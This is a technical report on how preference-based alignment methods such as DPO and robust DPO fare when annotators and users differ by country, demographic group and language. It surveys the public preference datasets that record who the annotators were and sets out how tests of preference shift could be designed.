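# Testing alignment methods when preferences differ by country, demographic group and language

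## Preference data and what it means for preferences to shift

Developers of language models usually end training with a stage called alignment, in which they adjust the model so that people like its answers better. They use a preference dataset, which contains prompts, two or more candidate answers to each, and a record of which answer somebody preferred. The annotators who make these judgements are few compared with the model's eventual users, and may differ from them in country, age, language and outlook. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the usual approach as learning a single model of human taste from a limited pool of annotators and then applying it to billions of users. How well this approach works depends on what the data contain and on how training turns them into behaviour.

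### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user writes, "My mother-in-law wants to move in with us. How do I tell her no?" A language model that can already follow instructions generates two answers. Answer 1 is a short, firm script for the refusal. Answer 2 suggests that the couple talk it over with her and look for some arrangement short of living together. An annotator reads both and picks one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) represents this choice, without any information about the annotator, as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.

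People disagree about such pairs, so the standard treatment works with probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the two scores:

$$p(\text{answer 1 preferred to answer 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers to the prompt, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both does not change it.

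Nobody observes the hidden scores. A reward model estimates them. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training looks for the parameters $\phi$ under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))\big]$$

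where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the records in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss is small when the preferred answers get clearly higher scores than the rejected ones.

Suppose a reward model is trained on the choices of 100 annotators, 75 of whom choose the firm script. The loss on this pair is lowest when the logistic function of the score gap equals 0.75, which happens at a gap of about 1.10. The 25 dissenters only make the gap smaller than it would be if everyone agreed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. It also sets out a proof that, given unlimited data and complete freedom in choosing the scores, the reward model ranks answers by how often a random person would prefer them to a random rival answer,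 a voting rule called the Borda count. Like an election result, the ranking therefore depends on whose preferences were collected.

### The DPO loss

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best model under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. They then solve this for the reward:

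$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $u_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which tuning has raised the log-probability of an answer. Then the loss is

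$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference tuning.
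- $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. A small $\beta$ lets the tuned model move far away.
- $\mathbb{E}$, $\mathcal{D}$, $\sigma$ and the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ have the same meaning as before.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly on records where the model currently ranks the rejected answer higher.

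Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and 75% of annotators prefer the firm script. At the exact minimum of the loss on this pair, the odds of the firm script against its rival are $3^{1/0.1} = 3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times what they were in the reference model. The model would then almost always choose the firm script, even though a quarter of annotators prefer its rival. A real training run may not reach that minimum, but Halpern and colleagues make the same general point that a small gap in score can move a lot of probability when the penalty is weak.

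### Three kinds of shift

The data behind all this have four parts, and each of them can change between training and use. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, a proposal for a more robust version of DPO, describe a preference dataset as a mixture of groups and factor each group's data into prompts, answer pairs and preference labels. Written out as one product, with $g$ for the person's group and $s$ for the choice the person makes:

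$$P(g, x, y_1, y_2, s) = P(g)\cdot P(x \mid g)\cdot P(y_1,y_2 \mid x, g)\cdot P(s \mid x, y_1, y_2, g)$$

| Part | What it describes | Name of a change in it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(g)$ | who the users are | group-mixture shift | the product launches in a second country |
| $P(x \mid g)$ | what they ask | prompt shift | the same users start asking about tax forms |
| $P(y_1,y_2 \mid x,g)$ | which answers they see | change in candidate answers | a new model version writes at greater length |
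| $P(s \mid x,y_1,y_2,g)$ | which answer they prefer | preference shift | the same users, shown the same two answers, now choose differently |

The change in candidate answers matters less here, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as a common source of error, because a tuned model may write answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. Jian and Yang leave it out of their method because a finished dataset already contains its answer pairs.

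The boundary between group-mixture shift and preference shift depends on what the dataset records. To see why, return to the mother-in-law and suppose that there are two groups of users. In group A, 80% prefer answer 1, the firm script. In group B, 30% do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the preferences of a whole population as the average of its groups' preferences, weighted by their shares. If 90% of the annotators come from group A, then answer 1 gets

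0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.

If 90% of the eventual users come from group B, it gets

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%.

A model that always gives answer 1 therefore pleases three in four annotators but only about one in three users, even though no individual has changed their mind. Training worked correctly, since the reward model's score gap of 1.10 was exactly right for the annotators. For the users, the correct gap would be about −0.62, which puts answer 2 ahead.

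This is a pure group-mixture shift if the data include group labels, but without them we can see only that people now choose differently between the same two answers to the same prompt, which is the definition of a preference shift. The weights can also change while the overall user base stays the same, because each weight is a group's share of the people who ask this particular question. If group B starts asking it more often, group B's weight rises.

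### Why a fall in performance does not identify its cause

Suppose a developer knows only that satisfaction was 75% among annotators and is 35% among users. The change from group A to group B could explain the drop. Alternatively, the population could still be 90% group A, with group A's liking for the firm script down from 80% to about 36%. Or users could have exactly the annotators' tastes but ask about other things, on which the model's answers please only 35% of them. Each cause needs a different fix. If the mix of groups has changed, a developer who has group labels can give the few existing records from group B more weight. A change of taste within group A makes the old labels obsolete and requires new ones, and unfamiliar questions require new prompts.

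Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, examine the same ambiguity with census data. Their model, trained on data from West Virginia to predict from demographic information whether a person has a job, was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, or people with identical demographics may find work at different rates in the two states. In the second case, the West Virginia data may be of little further use. To separate the explanations, Cai and colleagues compare the model's errors in the two states over the kinds of people who are common in both. With preference data, researchers can similarly have both populations judge the same answers to the same prompts, so that any difference in their choices cannot be due to differences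 in what they ask.

Prompt shift alone can make a model perform much worse. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted English prompts that real users had sent to OpenAI's models by date, type of user and location. The nine locations included California, Paris and Tokyo. They trained small open models on the prompts and recorded answers from one group, tested them on prompts from another, and compared each with a model trained on the test group's own data. Across 192 pairings, the model trained on a different group lost 73% of the comparisons on average. GPT-4o judged every comparison with the same instructions, so regional differences in taste can't have affected the result. Without knowing this, a reader could mistake poor performance in Tokyo by a model trained on Californian data for a difference in preferences.

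### The claim under test

In the abstract of *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) write that user preferences vary significantly across geographical regions, demographics, linguistic patterns and cultural trends, and that the resulting preference shift "leads to catastrophic alignment failures in many real-world applications". Their introduction makes the weaker claim that a model may fail catastrophically when its users' preferences do not match the training data. They support this claim by citing earlier work and do not report observing such a failure among real users themselves. One illustration in the paper has the same structure as the two-group example, with a training population that mostly favours one completion and a test population that favours the other. They propose robust training, which prepares the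 model for the worst case among all data distributions close to the training data.

The experiments contain no regional, demographic or language groups. Reward models supplied the preference labels, and the authors simulated the shift by changing which reward scores counted in the evaluation. This approach is reasonable because the experimenter can control the size of the shift and keep the prompts the same throughout, which is hard to do with real populations. But a change in reward scores is not the same as a difference between, say, Brazilian and Japanese users, and the paper's limitations section, which covers data coverage and computing costs, does not discuss this. The rest of this report examines the gap between the two kinds of shift and whether gains on the first carry over to the second.

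### Measures

Accuracy here is the share of preferences for which the answer with the higher score is the one the person chose. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy in any group. In the example, a model that always predicts answer 1 has an accuracy of 75% among all annotators, 80% in group A and 30% in group B, so its worst-group accuracy is 30%. Every mixture of the two groups gives an accuracy between 30% and 80%, so accuracy cannot fall below 30% if only the mixture changes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) bases a training method on this bound. Accuracy can fall below 30% if preferences within the groups change or a third group is added.

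A model can predict the average preference correctly while being wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size that choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that swaps the two, predicting 0.2 and 0.8. Its overall prediction of 50% is still correct.

Raising satisfaction in the worst-off group involves a tradeoff. A model that cannot distinguish users in group A from users in group B serves the less satisfied group best by giving each answer half the time. It then pleases 50% of the people in either group, whereas the annotators alone would have allowed 75%.

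Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, human or machine, prefers one model's answer to another's. Because of ties, two models' win rates may not add up to 100%. In one of Seegmiller and Preum's tests, a model trained on older prompts lost 53% of comparisons to a model with newer data and tied 15%, so its win rate was only about 30%. Win rate also depends on the judge. A model that gives answer 1 beats a model that gives answer 2 in 80% of comparisons when the judges come from group A, but in 30% when they come from group B. Using one judge for all populations therefore makes a preference shift impossible to detect from win rates.

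A held-out group is a country, language or demographic group whose judgements are used only for testing. Halpern and colleagues list three ways a learned preference model has to generalize: to new answers, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users. Holding out a group tests the third, but isolates it from the other two only if the group judges the same prompts and answers as everyone else. The dataset must also record who gave each judgement, which the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ alone does not.

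## Which public datasets say who gave the preference, and why there are few

A researcher who wants to hold out data from Brazil, or from people over 55, needs a preference dataset that links each judgement to a person and gives that person's country or age. Few public datasets do. The three main ones come from a university-led team, Meta and a recruitment company, and their differences determine which tests each can support.

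### Datasets that describe the annotator

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first filled in a survey on their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, command of English, and countries of birth and residence. They then talked with language models about topics they chose themselves. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, replied to the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In later turns the participant scored two replies from the model they had liked best. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored answers. A pseudonymous ID links each score to the participant's survey, so researchers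 can select the judgements of, say, retired men in the United Kingdom. They can also turn the scores into comparisons. For example, if someone gives four answers 80, 60, 60 and 20, those scores produce five ordered pairs and one tie.

Meta's Community Alignment is larger than PRISM and less tied to English. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who picked the best of four answers in 233,319 comparisons. About 66% of the comparisons are not in English, and 44% include the annotator's written reason for the choice. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

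For testing preference shift, the most useful part of Community Alignment is a set of 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the same candidate answers, although the people who judged a given prompt may not come from several countries. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so an Indian and a British participant never scored the same answers, and a difference between their scores may come from what they asked.

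HUMAINE has by far the most participants. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant wrote to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then answered five comparative questions, including which model won overall. The reported total of 119,890 judgements appears to count each question separately, since dividing by five gives 23,978 conversations, or about one per person. The authors work for Prolific, which has an interest in showing that paid and balanced samples are better than anonymous volunteers. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that HUMAINE has since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, each vote recorded with the voter's age, country of residence, ethnicity and political affiliation.

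### Datasets that record the language, or nothing

Far more votes come from arenas, websites where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by the French government. By 7 February 2026, its visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the prompts were in French. Visitors need no account, and the site keeps only a short-term session ID. It therefore records the language used but not who voted or where they were, so a vote in French may come from Paris, Dakar or Montreal.

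Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and its makers expect more than 1.5 million students to reach it in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for digital skills. If teenagers prefer shorter answers than adults do, the data will drift towards short answers as teenagers' share of the votes grows. Because the dataset doesn't include ages, nobody will be able to tell this group-mixture shift from a change in adults' preferences.

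The best-known arena, once called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, also lets people vote anonymously. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 Arena comparisons between websites built by models, 6,390 of which are public. Each record includes the user's prompt, the steps the two models took, the finished websites and the vote, but not who cast it.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an older, widely used dataset, has demographic information only for its annotators as a group. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their alignment data, reports that all the annotators lived in the United States, 68% were White and about 80% were 45 or younger. The released records do not show which of the 115 annotators made which choice, so a researcher cannot hold out the older annotators' choices for testing.

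| Dataset | People | Size | Countries and languages | Recorded about the annotator | Several people per prompt | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 sets of two to four scored answers | 75 countries of birth; 99% English | age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, countries of birth and residence | no | individual scores with IDs |
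| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 choices among four answers | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India; 66% not English | country, age, gender, ethnicity | yes, for 2,582 prompts | individual choices |
| HUMAINE, first version | 23,404 | 119,890 answers to comparative questions | UK, US | age, country, ethnicity, politics | no | individual judgements |
| compar:IA | unknown | over 250,000 votes | 89% French; country unknown | session ID only | no | votes, under the Etalab 2.0 licence |
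| Arena web development | unknown | 6,858 votes | not among the fields | nothing | no | 6,390 votes |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 choices | US; English | nothing in the records | no | choices without IDs |

Licences also limit how teams can use the data. Termignon and colleagues release theirs under Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open licence, but add a restriction for answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones. Others may use those answers for analysis and evaluation but not for training, so a team could test a tuned model on the votes about them but could not use those votes to tune it.

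Other datasets describe their annotators carefully but do not record which of two model answers those people prefer. In DICES, several people of varied backgrounds rate each conversation for safety. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) uses about 23,000 annotations, ten for each scenario, in which raters chose the preferable action in a situation, and it compares raters by demographic group. PLURAL, a dataset by Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), starts from the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries, which language models used to write about 500,000 preference records. These datasets can show that groups differ in their values or in what they find unsafe, but inferring which model answers each group would prefer requires a further assumption.

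### Small groups inside large datasets

PRISM covers 75 countries, but has very few respondents from some of them. Agarwal and colleagues found nine respondents from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil, one from Malaysia and none from Zimbabwe, and left PRISM out of their experiments because it had too little data to tune a model to a country. At 19 comparisons each, nine people supply about 170 comparisons, on topics that each of them picked. With so few people, individual tastes could be mistaken for a national preference, for example if three of the nine respondents from India like blunt answers.

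The United Kingdom and the United States account for over 40% of PRISM's participants. Even for these two countries, the subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity has only 473 people, according to Zhang and colleagues.

HUMAINE avoids this problem at the country level by covering just two countries, but the problem recurs for groups within each country. Petrova and colleagues set recruitment targets for 22 groups: three age bands in each country, four ethnic groups in each, three political groups in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Every group has at least 1,848 comparisons. But the targets apply to one attribute at a time, so they don't ensure that there are enough people in each of the 36 combinations of age, ethnicity and politics in the United States or the 60 in the United Kingdom. The statistical analysis handles this by adding up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity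 and politics. If older Hispanic Republicans had preferences that none of these three labels predicts on its own, the analysis would miss them.

Each group's votes are also divided among pairs of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* keeps only 15 of HUMAINE's models, so that the comparisons within each group link all of them. Those 15 models form 105 pairs. The largest of the four ethnic groups it lists has 14,266 votes, or about 136 per pair. The smallest has 1,392, or about 13 per pair, and a split of eight to five is weak evidence that the group prefers one model to the other.

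### The cost and reach of recruitment

Some explanations for the scarcity of such data are better supported than others. Dataset builders report from direct experience that recruitment is limited, that English tends to dominate and that labels are averaged. The influence of data-protection law and commercial secrecy is partly inferred.

Money is the obvious obstacle, and PRISM's payments give a rough idea of how much is needed. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or £15,750 for 1,500 people, excluding the recruitment platform's fees and the cost of running the models. Recruiting 300 people, the smallest census-matched sample that Prolific could provide, from each of 75 countries would require 26,250 hours of work, which would cost about £236,000 at PRISM's rate. Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's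 country and education. At their rates, the same work would cost between $735,000 and $2.4 million. Most university groups could not afford this, but a large AI company could.

Recruitment platforms also do not reach everyone, whatever the pay. Kirk and colleagues could get census-matched samples only in the United Kingdom and the United States. Elsewhere, Prolific's workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. The team set up separate studies for 33 countries, requiring each to have more than one eligible worker. Agarwal and colleagues had the same problem, finding too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to judge their models. They did find 68 evaluators in India, but 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

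Polling companies can reach a broader range of people. For a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues had the pollster YouGov recruit 15,000 people across the five countries in Community Alignment, with samples that matched each population by age, gender, education and region. These people chose among prepared answers to 60 fixed prompts. The multi-turn conversations and written reasons in Community Alignment itself came from paid annotators on a data-labelling platform. The dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, which Zhang and colleagues avoid calling representative. It was hard, even for Meta, to get a representative sample and detailed preference data from the same people.

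### The dominance of English

All the comparisons in HH-RLHF are in English, as are 99% of those in PRISM. Termignon and colleagues cite a figure of 1.5% for the share of French in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the largest earlier release of arena conversations. Zhang and colleagues know of only one other open multilingual collection of human preferences, OpenAssistant, which is mostly in English and Spanish.

A study's language also limits who can take part. PRISM accepted only English speakers, so its nine Japanese respondents are people who do paid studies in English on a foreign website. They are an unusual group, and most Japanese people would not talk to a chatbot in English, so a method that does well on them may not work as well for Japanese people in general.

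compar:IA suggests that this cause is among the easier ones to remove. It opened in October 2024, and sixteen months later it held what appears to be one of the largest open collections of French preferences, gathered from unpaid visitors. It did so by being in French, by needing no account and by having a route into schools. Its coverage of other languages is as thin as PRISM's coverage of Brazil, with 1,067 prompts in German, 384 in Arabic and 234 in Portuguese. Since November 2025 its makers have been adapting the site to further languages, and they plan to publish data from other countries, beginning with Denmark.

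### Averaged labels

Some publishers initially released less information than they had collected. The clearest case is NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, in which five annotators scored the answers but the first release gave only the mean of their scores. A mean of 3 could come from five 3s, or from two 1s, one 3 and two 5s, so the mean alone doesn't show whether the annotators agreed or sharply disagreed. NVIDIA later published the individual scores.

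Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue for keeping such disagreement in a short paper, *Position*. They write that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several annotators' judgments into one label. They cite a study of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes. Averaging therefore removes mostly real differences of opinion. These two datasets also make it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' claim that Community Alignment is the first preference dataset in which several people judge the same prompt. Its real advantage is that it also records who those people were.

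To test a method on a held-out group, researchers need a dataset whose publisher releases individual scores and describes the annotators. From the scores alone, they can see that two of five people disliked an answer, but not whether the disagreement reflects country, generation or mood.

### Privacy law and the risk of recognition

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, prohibits processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concern health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and includes safeguards. Article 9 does not list age, gender or country of residence, but the GDPR's general rules still cover them.

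Existing datasets show that data protection law does not always prevent projects from describing their annotators. Community Alignment has samples balanced by ethnicity in France and Italy, both in the EU. HUMAINE records the party preferences of people in the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR. PRISM asked about religion and ethnicity after an ethics board had approved the study and participants had given informed consent, and it let them decline to answer. The law adds work and legal risk, which may well discourage other projects from asking. But Termignon and colleagues say compar:IA lacks these details because they wanted people to be able to vote at once, without an account.

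People in small groups may be easy to identify, even if they consented to share their data. PRISM's single respondent from Brazil stands out by country alone, and the dataset also includes that person's age, religion, marital status, employment status and conversations about things that matter to them. An acquaintance who knew that they had taken part could probably find them despite the pseudonym. Larger samples can have the same problem. PLURAL's 100 survey respondents per country, divided by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, fall into 24 cells with an average of about four people each, and adding another attribute such as religion would leave many people alone in their cell. Publishers can make the details less precise, for example by giving age bands instead of ages, but researchers can then no longer use the original details to define a held-out group.

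compar:IA again provides the clearest record of data lost to privacy concerns. Before publication, a language model checks every conversation for personal or sensitive information. If it finds any, the makers drop the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of conversations from the open release. Termignon and colleagues cite the risk of re-identification and the requirements of the GDPR. They decided against masking individual passages because masking may miss sensitive details or distort the meaning. The loss is small but unlikely to be random, because people give away personal details when they ask about their health, families or jobs, and different groups' preferences could well differ on these topics.

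### What developers disclose

The companies that build the most widely used models used to publish a fair amount about their annotators. Chalkidis examined the documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and graded how fully it covered ten questions about alignment data. The most complete coverage dates from 2022 and 2023.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes about 40 contractors. About 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI chose them partly by how closely their rankings of answers agreed with those of its own researchers. This screening would narrow the range of preferences even if the applicants came from every country in the world. Anthropic's 2022 paper on HH-RLHF gives similar demographic details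 but reports no filter for agreement.

Later documents contain much less:

- OpenAI gives no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or its successors.
- Anthropic states that several outside platforms manage its data workers, whose tasks include choosing between model outputs. It mentions adding some non-English feedback for Claude 2, without an amount.
- Meta reports about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but neither the number of annotators nor their demographics.
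- Google writes that for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity. Whether preference data are among them is unclear.
- Alibaba's reports on Qwen do not describe how it hires or selects annotators.

Anthropic is also the only one of the five to have published human preference data from developing the models in the survey. OpenAI released 179,000 comparisons between summaries and 16,900 between long answers, but both collections come from projects before InstructGPT.

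Chalkidis considers the lack of published data expected, because companies compete fiercely and treat data as valuable property. That is plausible, since a rival could train on the data directly, but none of the documents he quotes gives this reason. He stresses other explanations for the decline in disclosure. Companies now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, and they may have little new to report about human feedback. They also rely increasingly on feedback from models. Meta's report on Llama 3 states that most of its training data is "model-generated". When a model supplies the preference label, there is no annotator's country or age to record.

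Meta's conduct fits the commercial explanation fairly well. It has not released the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2, but it paid for Community Alignment and released it publicly. A company may be more willing to release data collected to study differences between people than data that shaped a product. Arena is a similar, smaller case: it withheld 468 of the 6,858 website comparisons, citing only "internal filtering policies".

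Readers of these models' documentation cannot find out how many people's preferences were used, where those people live, or whether the company dropped annotators who disagreed with its staff. Chalkidis notes that journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource this work to poorer countries, which the companies do not acknowledge in their documentation. For the newest models in his survey, it is unclear whether human comparisons were used at all.

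Outsiders also cannot see the feedback that companies collect from their own users. Termignon and colleagues think proprietary systems probably gather large amounts of interaction data in many languages. A company that stores users' ratings with their locations could compare countries on a far larger scale than PRISM or Community Alignment allows, and check whether satisfaction falls where users least resemble the annotators. The documents in Chalkidis's survey do not show whether any of the five has done so.

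## What a test across real populations has to measure

Suppose a company has tuned one model with plain DPO and another with a robust method, both on records from American annotators, and wants to know which to offer in Brazil. It shows Brazilians pairs of answers and counts how often each model gives the higher score to the answer they choose. An answer's score is the amount by which tuning has raised its log-probability. The robust model scores the chosen answer higher 61% of the time. The company cannot tell from that figure alone whether the robust method helped.

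### The advantage over plain DPO

The quantity of interest is the robust method's advantage over plain DPO in each population. With $A$ for accuracy or any other measure of success:

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = A_{\text{target}}(\text{robust}) - A_{\text{target}}(\text{DPO}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{train}} = A_{\text{train}}(\text{robust}) - A_{\text{train}}(\text{DPO})$$

Some invented results show why a test needs both numbers:

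| | Accuracy, training population | Accuracy, target population | $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 70% | 58% | | |
| Method 1 | 69% | 61% | −1 | +3 |
| Method 2 | 73% | 61% | +3 | +3 |
| Method 3 | 60% | 58% | −10 | 0 |

Method 1 behaves as a robust method should, losing a little on the training population and gaining more on the target population. Method 2 is a better way of training, and its gain is unrelated to the change of population. Method 3 loses only two points between populations, compared with twelve for DPO, but it improves results for neither. Target scores alone would not separate Method 1 from Method 2, and judging only by the size of the drop would favor Method 3. Miller points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that a model's test score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in comparison with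 another model's score.

The comparison is fair only if DPO and the robust method get the same records and have their settings chosen with equal care. Neither method's settings may be chosen using the target population's judgements. If a researcher uses the robust method's score in Brazil to decide how large a change the method should guard against, the researcher has trained it on Brazilian data, if only slightly.

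### Five ways to set up the test

| Design | Test data | What can differ from training |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | random comparisons, mostly from people also in training | nothing but chance |
| Split by person | everything from people left out of training | the individuals, but not the population |
| Held-out group | everything from one country, language or age band | prompts, answers and preferences, all at once |
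| Reweighting | groups already in the data, counted in the target population's shares | the mixture of groups |
| Common items | the same prompts and answers, judged by each group | preferences only |

Machine learning datasets are usually split at random into training and test sets. In PRISM, the typical participant made 19 comparisons, so a random split would put about 15 of them in the training set and four in the test set. The model would then be tested on people whose preferences it had already trained on.

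Splitting the data by person removes this overlap. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries. One reply in each pair drew on stored personal details about them. The team trained on four fifths of the participants, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every participant had been in the test group. The criteria for scoring replies also came only from the training participants. The result applies to new people recruited the same way, through Prolific.

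Testing on a held-out group most closely resembles launching a product in a new country, because the group's members bring their own questions. If the robust model beats DPO there, the company has a good reason to offer it. But the test can't show why it won, because groups may ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues point out that if men asked about aliens more than women did, and GPT-4 answered those questions poorly, men would appear to dislike GPT-4. In PRISM, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans raised abortion more often than participants from any other region.

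*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), a study of toxicity ratings, has the same problem because different groups mostly rated different comments. The paper therefore compares models only within a group. By the same rule, we can compare the robust model with DPO among Brazilians, but we can't treat the gap between Brazilian and American accuracy as a measure of taste.

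Only the common-items design holds prompts and answers fixed, and a little algebra shows what this achieves. Suppose the two models rank the answers differently on a share $d$ of the pairs. On all other pairs they are right or wrong together, whoever is judging. On the disputed pairs, let $q$ be the share of a group's choices that side with the robust model. The advantage in that group is then

$$\Delta = d\,q - d\,(1-q) = d\,(2q-1)$$

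With $d$ at 15%, the advantage is zero in a group that splits evenly on the disputed pairs, and five points in a group that prefers the robust model two-thirds of the time on those pairs. Since $d$ is the same for both groups, the advantage can differ between them only because of people's choices.

Existing studies come close to this design but don't fully meet it. For *Jury Duty* (2026), five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answered the same questions about the same images. All ten were fluent in both cultures, which, as the paper acknowledges, probably made the two groups more alike. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts in advance for Community Alignment to measure disagreement within a prompt, but they chose which uses to cover partly based on where an earlier survey had found the most variation. Differences on these prompts may therefore be larger than on everyday ones. *CuBEs*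 (2026) recruited at least five annotators from each of 12 cultures and gave each annotator 31 tasks tuned to a culture. There were 372 tasks in all, which is 12 times 31, so Nigerians and Germans apparently judged different conversations. Such data can show how well a model matches each culture's judgements, but not whether two cultures disagree about the same answer.

Common items have their own weaknesses. The target population might never use the chosen prompts, and comparing across languages means translating the answers. People may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeating the question will not reveal these differences, since each person may apply their own meaning consistently.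 Asking which answer people would rather receive, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, leaves less to interpret than asking which is more helpful.

### Reweighting to a target population

If the data contain every group that matters but in the wrong proportions, researchers can often correct this afterwards. They calculate the result within each group, then average those results, weighting each group by its share of the target population, a method survey statisticians call poststratification.

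Suppose that 70% of the judges in a sample are young and 30% are old, and that the robust model's win rate against DPO is 60% among the young and 45% among the old. The raw figure is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% = 55.5%.

For a target population that is 40% young, it becomes

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%.

Most of the apparent advantage came from having too many young judges. If fewer than a third of the target population were young, DPO would win.

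The correction makes the result less precise. Each old judge now counts for 3.5 times as much as each young one, so chance differences among the relatively few old judges affect the result more. If individual judgements vary about equally in the two groups, 1,000 comparisons in this example give the same precision as 700 from a sample with the right proportions.

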